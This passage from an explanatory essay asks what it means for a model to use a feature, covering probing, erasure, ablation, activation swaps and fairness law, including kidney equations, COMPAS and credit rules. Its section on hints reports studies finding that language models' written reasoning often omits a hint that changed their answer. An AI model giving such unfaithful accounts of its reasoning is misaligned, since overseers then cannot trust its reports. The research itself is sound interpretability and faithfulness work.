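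The third criterion is whether editing a feature can correct the model's errors. If a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, a researcher might suspect that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher would edit the activations until the probes classified the word as a noun, then see whether the judgement improved.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. For claims about use, the tie to a task seems to be an advantage. A model may need to know whether a noun is singular to choose a verb form, but not to judge whether a review is favourable. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the related point that information in one brain area may be easy to decode, but plays no part in producing behaviour if it never reaches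 other areas.

Taken literally, though, the requirement to leave all other properties alone is too strong. In a network whose last step is a weighted sum, that sum is a probe for the target. An edit that left every probe for the target unchanged would therefore leave the output unchanged, and the network would count as using nothing. In practice, as Harding accepts, researchers can control for only a limited set of properties, and that set cannot include the target.

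### Erasing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased properties from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, to test whether the model used them. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A linear probe finds a direction in this space along which the property varies, and the researchers removed all variation in the activations along that direction. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed the variation along its direction too, and continued until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. In their first experiments, the word to be predicted was left in the input, so accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

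A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this property from BERT's last layer slightly raised its accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, how well the probe did had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy. But the lack of damage at the last layer doesn't show that the whole network ignores phrase boundaries, since earlier layers may already have used them. In most later experiments, the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training usually does. With the word hidden, the same erasure lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%.

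Flattening many directions can also destroy unrelated information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues flattened the same number of random directions and compared the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with the original method, INLP, and two more precise ones. *Mean projection* flattens only the directions that separate the average activations of the different classes. *LEACE* removes all the information that a linear probe could find, while changing the activations as little as possible. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure, and the table gives its accuracy after each method erased information about detailed parts of speech.

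| Method | Accuracy after erasing parts of speech | Accuracy after erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

INLP needed 765 projections, and erasing random directions did even more damage, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The other two methods needed only 45 projections, and erasing that many random directions did almost no harm. When the researchers supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to about 97%. This is good evidence that BERT's last step depends on information about parts of speech. In a related test with broader categories, accuracy fell mainly on words such as "the" and "and", and did not change on verbs.

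The running example shows what even a precise erasure can miss. Let a network have two internal units that hold x1 and x2, and let its output be their sum. The average of (x1, x2) is (−1, 1) when X2 is 1, and (1, −1) when X2 is −1. Mean projection flattens the direction between these two points, which replaces both numbers with their average:

(x1, x2) → (Y/2, Y/2).

No probe can now recover X2, yet the two numbers still add up to Y, so by this test the network does not use X2. The same happens with any suppressor in a well-fitted linear model. Moving the activations along the line between the two averages does not change the output, because the change is proportional to the difference between the average outputs, which is zero. LEACE leaves the output unchanged for the same reason.

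INLP gives a different result. Its first probe relies on x2 alone, because x2 separates the two values of X2 by the widest margin. After the first round erases x2, a probe can still guess X2 correctly 75% of the time from x1, so the second round erases x1 as well. The network has nothing left and can only guess. Erasing two random directions would have the same effect, so comparing INLP with this control gives no evidence of use either.

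Precisely erasing X2 resembles changing X2 in the world, because it removes the traces of X2 from both x1 and x2. Someone who thinks the model only removes X2 will consider the result correct. Setting only the second unit to 0 resembles overwriting the recorded input, and it does lower accuracy.

### Removing a component

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can *ablate*, or disable, a component they think carries it. They replace the component's output with zeros, its average, or its output on an unrelated input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used outputs from unrelated inputs to disable one layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how far the score of the model's preferred answer fell on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player plays.

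In one experiment, removing part of a network lowered the score of the right answer much less than researchers expected. Changes in later layers compensated for the removal, most strongly in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use it, as in cases of overdetermination.

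McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for the removal in two ways. Sometimes a later layer contributed more to the answer. In other cases, later layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. The paper illustrates the second pattern with a quantity x that reaches the output both directly and through a component that subtracts it, so the output is x − x. Changing x then has no overall effect, and the same is true in the running example when X2 changes in the world.

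Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the process by which a network compensates for a removal was already running before it, rather than being a reserve that starts only after a failure. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict.

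If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay level and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 components followed roughly straight lines:

contribution = constant + slope · signal.

Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The slope was negative for 52 of the components, so they opposed the main neurons even in the undisturbed model and opposed them less as the signal weakened. In the model Gemma, one neuron's contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened the signal and then reversed it with increasing strength. The neuron was already part of the calculation in the undisturbed model, although removing it there would have made the model more confident in the right verdict. The study covers only true-or-false verdicts, and the researchers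 chose the components for their links to words about truth, so opposition may be less common elsewhere.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that disabling a neuron can have a very different effect from removing its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The midpoint, 5, is neutral, and the signal is a difference of 1 in either direction. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it 5 below the midpoint, which signals "false" five times as strongly as a false statement does. If the statement is false, disabling the neuron would therefore strengthen the correct signal.

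### Swapping activity between inputs

Swapping activations avoids having to choose a neutral value. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one property, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as it would if the property had changed. Ahmad and colleagues did this with 532 pairs of true and false statements in a version of the language model Llama. For each pair, they added the model's preference for "true" on the true statement to its preference for "false" on the false one. The total averaged 7.78. Swapping the value of a single neuron reduced it by 53%, to 3.67.

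This is stronger evidence of use than a successful probe, because changing the neuron's value moved the verdict in the expected direction. But a swap combines part of one run with the rest of another, and the network might never produce that combination by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with activations that lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

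They found that three common kinds of edit also moved activations outside their natural range in practice. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But an edit can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive, and the output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. They mention experiments that multiply internal values by up to 15. In the clinic's model, multiplying an age of 70 by 15 gives 1,050, which activates the branch that returns the file number. The file number would then affect the output, but this would not be evidence of how the model handles real patients' data.

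Searching for the best place to make an edit adds to the risk. Grant and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others showing that a search can find a direction that affects behaviour through activity that does not normally vary between inputs. Grant and colleagues partly address this by penalising edits that push activations outside their natural range. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less effective.

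Some swaps produce real cases. In the running example, swapping the value of the second unit does so whenever x1 is 0, and the output then changes. So X2 counts as used when we test by swapping a unit, but as unused when we test by erasing the property with mean projection.

### A test without edits

Some properties are hard to edit at all. A doctor may want to know whether a network uses the symmetry of a skin lesion, but there are many ways to make a lesion in a photograph less symmetrical, and most of them also change its area and outline. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that needs only the property, the prediction and the true label for each case. It counts a property X as used if X and the prediction P remain dependent once the true label is known:

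X and P are not independent given Y.

If two quantities depend on each other, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. The prediction P cannot cause a property X of the picture, because it comes later. The true label could be a common cause, because it affects the picture and, through the picture, the prediction. Looking only at cases with the same label rules this out. If X and P still vary together in those cases, Reimers and colleagues conclude that X influences P.

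The researchers tried the test on small noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven different patterns of pixels occurred in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the two apart. The network had a single filter, so the researchers could inspect it to see which pattern the network had learned. All seven patterns were almost perfectly correlated with the output. Once the label was known, only the pattern in the filter still had a detectable connection with the output, so the test correctly identified the pattern the network had learned.

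In the running example, however, the output always equals Y, so once Y is known, the output is constant and therefore independent of every feature. By this test, the model uses neither X2 nor X1, and any other model that is always right would also count as using no features. The network for boxes and crosses was also always right, but the researchers tested its output score, which varied with the noise in each image. If they had tested its final decisions, they would have found no connection with any pattern.

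Reimers and colleagues encountered this case in an earlier paper, *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (2019). They tested an "oracle" that reported the true value without using the input. The test found that the oracle used no feature, which they rightly considered correct. But the model x1 + x2 computes exactly the same outputs from its inputs, and a test that receives only features, outputs and labels cannot distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that exclusive-or and effects that cancel out can violate the method's assumptions.

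The test gives the opposite result for a slightly worse model. With the small penalty on the weights discussed earlier, the output becomes roughly 0.84Y − 0.08X2. Among cases with the same Y, the output now varies with X2, so the test counts X2 as used, even though the weight on x2 has fallen from 1 to 0.76. The test detects the noise left in the output, and it would have detected nothing if the model had relied on x2 enough to remove all of that noise.

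The test can also count a feature as used when the model ignores it but uses another feature that always matches it. Suppose two instruments always agree but are both wrong in one case in ten, and a model reads only the first. Among cases with the same true label, the model's output still matches the second instrument perfectly. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between features that determine each other.

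Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied the test to two models that judge from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready for harvest. Once the label was known, both models' outputs still depended on the diameter of the head, even though leaves hid it, but not on the diameter of the whole plant. The first model's outputs also depended on the date of the photograph, but those of the second, a corrected version, did not.

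The result about the date is useful because it points to a possible bias to investigate. The result about the head is harder to interpret because "ready" is a coarse label. Among ready plants, those with larger heads may also have different leaves, and the test would then indicate that a model uses head diameter even if it responded only to the leaves. Penzel and colleagues also note that no test of conditional independence is reliable for every kind of data, and they had only 194 test images.

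### Hints and stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. Reading this text seems to be an easier way to find out what a model used. To check whether the text can be trusted, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model gave another answer without the hint and now answers B, they count the hint as used. In those cases, they call the reasoning *unfaithful* if it doesn't mention the hint.

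This test intervenes on the input and checks whether the answer switches. It misses a hint that agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, even if the model relied on it, and it misses any influence too small to change the answer. Suppose a hint raises the probability of B from 10% to 45%, while the model's original answer falls from 80% to 50%. The hint counts as unused because the answer does not switch, although a much smaller rise, from 49% to 51%, would count as use because it does switch the answer. A switch also does not show whether the model treated the professor's view as evidence or the extra text affected the answer in some other way.

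Such tests led several researchers to distrust models' stated reasoning. Barez and others (2025) argued that a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation and called for further checks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reproduced the basic finding. In three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the answers that switched came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. The share was also high for two larger models, though it fell to 65% in one setting.

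But they dispute what this means. No short text can list everything that influenced a large calculation, so an omission may show only that the reasoning is incomplete. They first argue that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can still affect the answer. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. This shows that the model used the text it wrote, but not that the text fairly explained why the model wrote it.

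Their second argument comes from asking the same question many times. If the reasoning leaves out the hint only for lack of space, some attempts should mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it came close to 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts hardly helped these models. Even the 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

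1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%.

Someone who read a single attempt would then usually find no mention. The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and such errors add up over 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

The third argument separates two paths from the hint to the answer, one direct and one through the written reasoning. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects are

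direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning),

indirect effect = p(without hint, new reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning),

where the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the new reasoning did not mention the hint. So the reasoning was not merely a story added after the model had settled on an answer. In one larger model, with the hint in the metadata, the indirect effect was negative, which means that the new reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

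This evidence is consistent with a model that receives the professor's hint, writes an argument for B that it would not otherwise have written, and bases its answer partly on that argument. Zaman and Srivastava would call the reasoning incomplete, which is fair if a reader wants to know whether the written steps had any effect. But a reader who wants to know whether something improper swayed the model needs to know about the hint, which the reasoning omits even though it is the only thing known to have changed the answer.

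## Deployed systems and the law

Selection formulas contained suppressors long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. The psychologist Paul Horst, who explored the idea in 1941, later described an example from pilot selection in the Second World War. Tests of mechanical, numerical and spatial ability predicted success in pilot training, but verbal ability hardly did. Candidates took the other tests on paper, so good readers scored higher on them than their mechanical or spatial ability warranted. Giving the verbal score a negative weight improved the prediction because it subtracted the part of the other scores that came from reading well.

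*Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) reports that Horst expected formulas in general to give positive weights to features that correlate with the target and negative weights to suppressors. Suppose a mechanical test has a correlation of 0.4 with success as a pilot and 0.5 with a verbal score, which has no correlation with success. The mechanical test alone explains 16% of the variance in success, and both together explain 21%. The best weight on the verbal score is negative and half the size of the mechanical one. If two candidates have equal mechanical scores, the one with the lower verbal score therefore ranks higher. An examiner could truthfully tell the other candidate that a lower verbal score would have got him in, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that good readers make bad pilots.

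Pandey and Elliott also describe a study of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions. Level of education correlated with salary at only 0.014, but adding it to the model raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36%, and its weight was negative.

### A race term in a blood test

Doctors judge kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), roughly how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high creatinine level can mean that the kidneys are weak or that the body produces a lot of creatinine. The standard 2009 equation adjusted for age and sex and, as *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

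This factor could decide a diagnosis. An estimate below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, and multiplying an estimate of 55 by 1.159 raises it to 64. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that dropping the factor would raise the share of Black adults with estimates below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of about 981,000 people.

The argument for the factor was that Black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the factor and stresses that it never implied that Black patients had better kidneys, only that they had higher creatinine. On this account, the equation resembles the running example, with GFR as Y, creatinine as the contaminated measurement X1, and race as X2.

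Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 people with kidney disease, and their data fit this pattern quite well. Measured GFR averaged 47 in Black participants and 49 in the others. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine. But the researchers had deliberately sampled people across race and stages of disease, which may partly explain why race and GFR were nearly independent. Black Americans suffer disproportionately from kidney failure, so race is probably not a suppressor in the narrow sense in the general population.

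The usual explanation for the extra creatinine was muscle. *Retaining Race* cites a national survey in which Black participants had on average 11% more muscle than white ones. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* says that nobody had formally studied the claim. Hsu and colleagues tested whether body measurements could replace race. A model with creatinine, age and sex needed a race term of 12.8%. Adding fat-free mass lowered the term only to 12.4%, and the best combination of body and urine measurements left it at 8.7%, about two thirds of its original size. The paper on self-reported black ethnicity also cites another analysis of the same patients, in which accounting for body composition cut the bias from 20% to 3.3%, so the role of muscle is still uncertain. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene are associated with elevated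 serum creatinine* points to a partly genetic explanation.

A correction can improve accuracy even if nobody knows what it corrects for. But it then applies to everyone in the group, including a Black patient who has little muscle and none of those gene variants. Critics also objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that the race term ignored the diversity within racial groups. Neither objection depends on whether the equation used race as evidence of healthy kidneys or only to correct the creatinine reading.

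In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) had compared two ways of removing race. The first kept the old equation but skipped the multiplication, and the second refitted all the weights without race. The table gives the median errors in a separate group of 4,050 people, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

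| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation, factor skipped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race (adopted) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting split the error between the groups, in proportions that depend on how many Black participants are in the fitting data, but it did not narrow the gap between them.

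A better measurement removes the need for a correction. Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that also indicates GFR. Hsu and colleagues found that its level differed by only 0.03% between the groups at the same age, sex and measured GFR. An equation with cystatin C and no race term was off by a median of about 0.3 in both groups. In the running example, this is like replacing X1 with a more accurate measurement of Y, so that X2 is no longer needed as a correction. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C alongside creatinine to confirm estimates.

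The old factor also overcorrected for some of the patients for whom it mattered most. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race* examines Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, while their estimated GFR averaged 34.9 with the factor and 30.1 without it. US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls to 20, and the factor raised an estimate of 18 to 21.

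### Withholding the attribute

Many organisations try to avoid the question of use by withholding the protected attribute from the model. The hiring model from the first section shows what can go wrong. It reads an applicant's group to correct for a biased test, and it recommends exactly the good applicants, who make up half of each group.

Suppose the employer deletes the group from the model's inputs. The best the new model can do is recommend everyone who scored 2, reject everyone who scored −2, and toss a coin for those who scored 0. In the overrated group, the good applicants score 2 and the others score 0, so the model recommends 75% of the group. In the underrated group, the good applicants score 0 and the others score −2, so it recommends 25%. The output is now correlated with the group, even though the function no longer depends on it. The test score has become a proxy, a feature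 that carries information about another feature the model may not receive.

Importance scores do not reliably reveal whether a model's decisions differ between groups. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a feature X1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the protected attribute is its square, so one group has ±1 and the other ±2. The model returns a multiple of X1 and ignores the attribute, so the attribute's marginal Shapley value is zero. Its conditional Shapley value is also zero, because the average output is the same in both groups. But if the output is X1 itself and a lender accepts outputs above 1.5, it accepts half of the ±2 group and nobody from the ±1 group.

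### Fairness criteria as definitions of use

Raskutti and colleagues point out that common fairness criteria each require the protected attribute to be irrelevant in a particular sense. Each criterion therefore forbids one kind of use and permits others. The last two columns below show how the criteria apply to the hiring model with and without the group.

| Criterion | What it requires | Kind of use it forbids | With the group | Without the group |
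|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the output is independent of the group | marginal | meets it | fails |
| Equalised odds | the output is independent of the group once the target is known | conditional | meets it | fails |
| Equality of opportunity | the same, but only among cases with a positive target | conditional, in part of the population | meets it | fails |
| Individual fairness | changing the group in the input leaves the output unchanged | functional | fails | meets it |
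| Counterfactual fairness | setting the group leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged | causal | meets it if the group changes in the world | fails if the group changes in the world |

The two models have opposite results in every row. An employer who wants to say the model "does not use" group membership can make this true in the sense of the first three rows or of the fourth, but with this biased test, it can't be true of any useful model in both senses.

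Unlike the conditional definition of relevance, which holds the other features fixed, the conditional criteria hold the target fixed. Equalised odds is the test that Reimers and colleagues applied to neural networks, with group membership as the property. It has the same limitation, because a model that is always right passes regardless of which features it uses.

The fourth row also depends on a choice, in this case of who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), required similar people to receive similar outcomes but left open who counts as similar. Raskutti and colleagues turn this into a slope of zero with respect to the protected attribute. With two groups, the equivalent test is to swap one group for the other and see whether the outcome changes. Under that reading, the two applicants who scored 0 are similar,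 and the model mistreats one of them. If similarity means being equally good at the job, they are not similar, because only one of them would do it well.

The result for counterfactual fairness depends on the intervention. Changing only the group in the applicant's file swaps the two results in the last row. Like the causal definition of relevance, the criterion compares whole distributions, so it can miss a model's use of a feature. For example, a model that computes the exclusive-or of group membership and a fair coin would pass.

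Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, *equal treatment*, which requires the importance scores of a model's features, as well as its output, to be independent of the group. Since Shapley values add up to the output minus a constant, any model that meets this criterion also satisfies demographic parity. The hiring model that takes the group as an input does not meet it, because the marginal score of the test result is 0 or −2 in one group and 2 or 0 in the other.

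A model that seems fair can also fail the criterion. In one of the paper's examples, the model adds two features and does not receive group membership as an input. Members of one group have low values on the first feature and high values on the second, and the other group has the reverse. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, but the importance scores do not, so the model fails. Yet it applies the same calculation to everyone, so it is odd to call the treatment unequal.

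### Proxy use

The table of criteria that Raskutti and colleagues give has one more entry, *proxy fairness*. It requires that no feature carry information about the protected attribute beyond what the other features carry:

I(Xj; A | X−j) = 0,

where A is the protected attribute. This finds a feature that uniquely encodes the attribute, but two identical columns that give the applicant's neighbourhood would both pass. The condition also doesn't mention the model, so it can show that a proxy is available but not that the model uses it.

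According to *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a program makes *proxy use* of an attribute if it computes an intermediate quantity that is strongly associated with the attribute in the population and that influences the output. The quantity influences the output if replacing it with an independent random draw often changes the result. Someone has to set thresholds for both the association and the influence.

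Suppose a lender approves applicants who have enough income and do not live in the north of a city. Half of all applicants live in the north, where nine out of ten applicants belong to one ethnic group, while nine out of ten in the south belong to another. The lender never records ethnicity. Replacing each applicant's district with a random draw changes the decision for half of those who have enough income. The district is associated with ethnicity and influences the decision, so the lender makes proxy use of ethnicity. A lender would not make proxy use of ethnicity if it recorded the district but ignored it, or if it relied only on an income figure unrelated to ethnicity.

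The definition covers intermediate quantities, so it also includes proxies that no single input reveals. For example, two columns in a file might each be independent of the group even though their exclusive-or equals it. A program that computed the exclusive-or and acted on it would be using the group, but an auditor who checked the columns one at a time would not detect the proxy.

The definition still leaves borderline cases. In the hiring model that doesn't take group membership as an input, the test score shares half a bit of information with group membership, out of two bits in the pair. Whether the score counts as a proxy depends on the threshold, even though the model recommends one group three times as often as the other. In the model that does take group membership as an input, the group is a perfect "proxy", and redrawing it changes the recommendation in a quarter of cases. Using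 the group therefore counts as proxy use, even though it makes the output independent of the group. Datta and colleagues accept such results because their procedure detects proxy use and leaves a person to decide whether each use is appropriate.

It seems better for an auditor to ask what a use is for after finding it than to settle that question in the definition of use. The auditor can then allow for the corrections that Haufe and colleagues have in mind. A definition that excludes corrections would keep the auditor from examining them, and the kidney equation shows that a correction can be worth disputing.

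### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. It draws on a questionnaire of 137 items, none about race, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The score therefore cannot use race in the simplest functional sense, but people have disputed since 2016 whether it depends on race in some other sense.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. In a regression that controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

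The company, then called Northpointe, replied that the score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived how they are connected. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk. Then the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates as higher risk is

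p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · (1 − m).

In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. Even if v and m had been equal across the groups, the first factor would have made wrong ratings about 1.6 times as common among Black defendants. The difference in error rates therefore breaches equalised odds, but it is weak evidence that race affected the score by any route other than its link with reoffending. (The data also record new charges and not new crimes, so p itself may partly reflect how the police treat each group.)

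ProPublica's regression is better evidence, since it compares people with similar records. But Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the regression did not capture how the score varies with age. They estimated the relation from the lowest scores at each age and found a curve. After subtracting that curve, they tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal history. Adding race did not noticeably improve the predictions. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a regression that models age badly can wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race.

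On balance, the later analysis makes it doubtful that the score depends on race beyond its connection with age and criminal history. It doesn't rule out proxies, because age and arrests are associated with race in these data. The researchers couldn't check the function directly because the formula was secret and the public records lacked many of the answers it uses. ProPublica's main comparison tested whether the output is independent of race once the outcome is known, whereas Rudin and colleagues tested whether race adds information about the output once other features are known.

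COMPAS takes sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin objected to this, but the state's Supreme Court rejected his objection on two grounds. It held that including sex made the score more accurate because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that the defendant had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence. In the second ground, the court distinguished the model's use of sex from the judge's, so in its view a judge could rely on a score that depends on sex without relying on sex.

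### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to give the main reasons when they refuse credit. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender must name a factor, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

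This wording is the closest to functional dependence of all those compared here. It covers a suppressor, which would puzzle applicants at least as much as the age of a car, and it excludes a copy that the system never reads. The lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't need to show whether the factor was evidence or a correction.

The commentary doesn't require a particular method but describes two acceptable ones for scoring systems. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. For a model that adds up points, the first method amounts to ranking features by their marginal Shapley values.

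The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose that a lender scores applicants by x1 + x2, where X2 is a lawful suppressor, and approves those who reach 1. An applicant with (0, −1) fails. Compared with all applicants, who average 0 on both features, she falls short only on X2. The successful applicants have (0, 1) or (2, −1), with averages of 1 and 0, so compared with them she falls short by 1 on each feature. A lender using this formula could therefore lawfully tell her either that X2 was the reason or that both features were.

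Regulation B uses broader wording for protected attributes, forbidding a lender to take a prohibited basis, such as race or sex, "into account" in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. In ordinary English, that phrase covers using an attribute either as evidence or as a correction, so a lender could not defend a race term in its model by showing that the term only removed noise.

Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may include it, but may not assign a negative value to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older. The rule concerns the sign of the weight, so it would forbid a negative weight even if age had no negative association with repayment. A suppressor can have such a weight, as verbal ability did for pilot training.

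### "Because of" a characteristic

US employment law forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse "because of" a characteristic such as race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained "because of" with a test: change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Applied to a model, this would test for functional dependence at a single input.

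The case also shows that the answer depends on which of the employee's other features stay fixed when his sex is changed. An employer dismisses a man because he is attracted to men. The majority changed his sex and kept his attraction to men, which gives a woman attracted to men. The employer would not have dismissed her, so the majority concluded that the man lost his job because of sex. In a dissent, Justice Alito changed the man's sex but kept his sexual orientation, which gives a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed.

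The employer's rule is a form of exclusive-or because the outcome depends on whether two characteristics match. If equal shares of men and women are gay, dismissal is statistically independent of sex. The employers made a similar argument, that they treated men and women alike, but the majority rejected it because the statute protects individuals, not groups. Anyone who infers that a model does not use a feature because its output is independent of that feature would have to side with the employers.

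Changing one input at a time doesn't reveal what a decision was based on when two grounds are each sufficient. If a model computes "x1 or x2" and both are 1, changing either one alone leaves the output the same. Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1991, when it made an employer liable if race or sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it.

Using a feature can be unlawful even when it makes predictions more accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but found the practice unlawful because each woman would have paid less if she had been a man. Another 1991 provision applies almost directly to the hiring model in the running example. It forbids employers to adjust employment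 test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for tests that underrate one group, so an employer that adjusted scores to correct such a test would probably break the law, even though the correction would make its recommendations more accurate and more equal.

Legal scholars disagree about less direct uses of race. A developer might use race during training, for instance to find out which features predict well in each group, and then deploy a model that does not receive it. The deployed model then depends on race only through its training, which resembles Buijsman's point that a model's weights depend on its training data. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that the law does not forbid every such use, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that taking race into account to remove bias from a model need not be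 discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, questions the counterfactual test itself, arguing that race can't be switched while everything else about a person stays the same. This objection only partly applies to a model, because anyone can change the race recorded in a file. But what that change shows about the treatment of real people depends on what else about them would have been different had their race been different.

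### Health tools and the right to an explanation

A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services forbids health providers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients. It covers discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools have inputs that "measure" one of these characteristics, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

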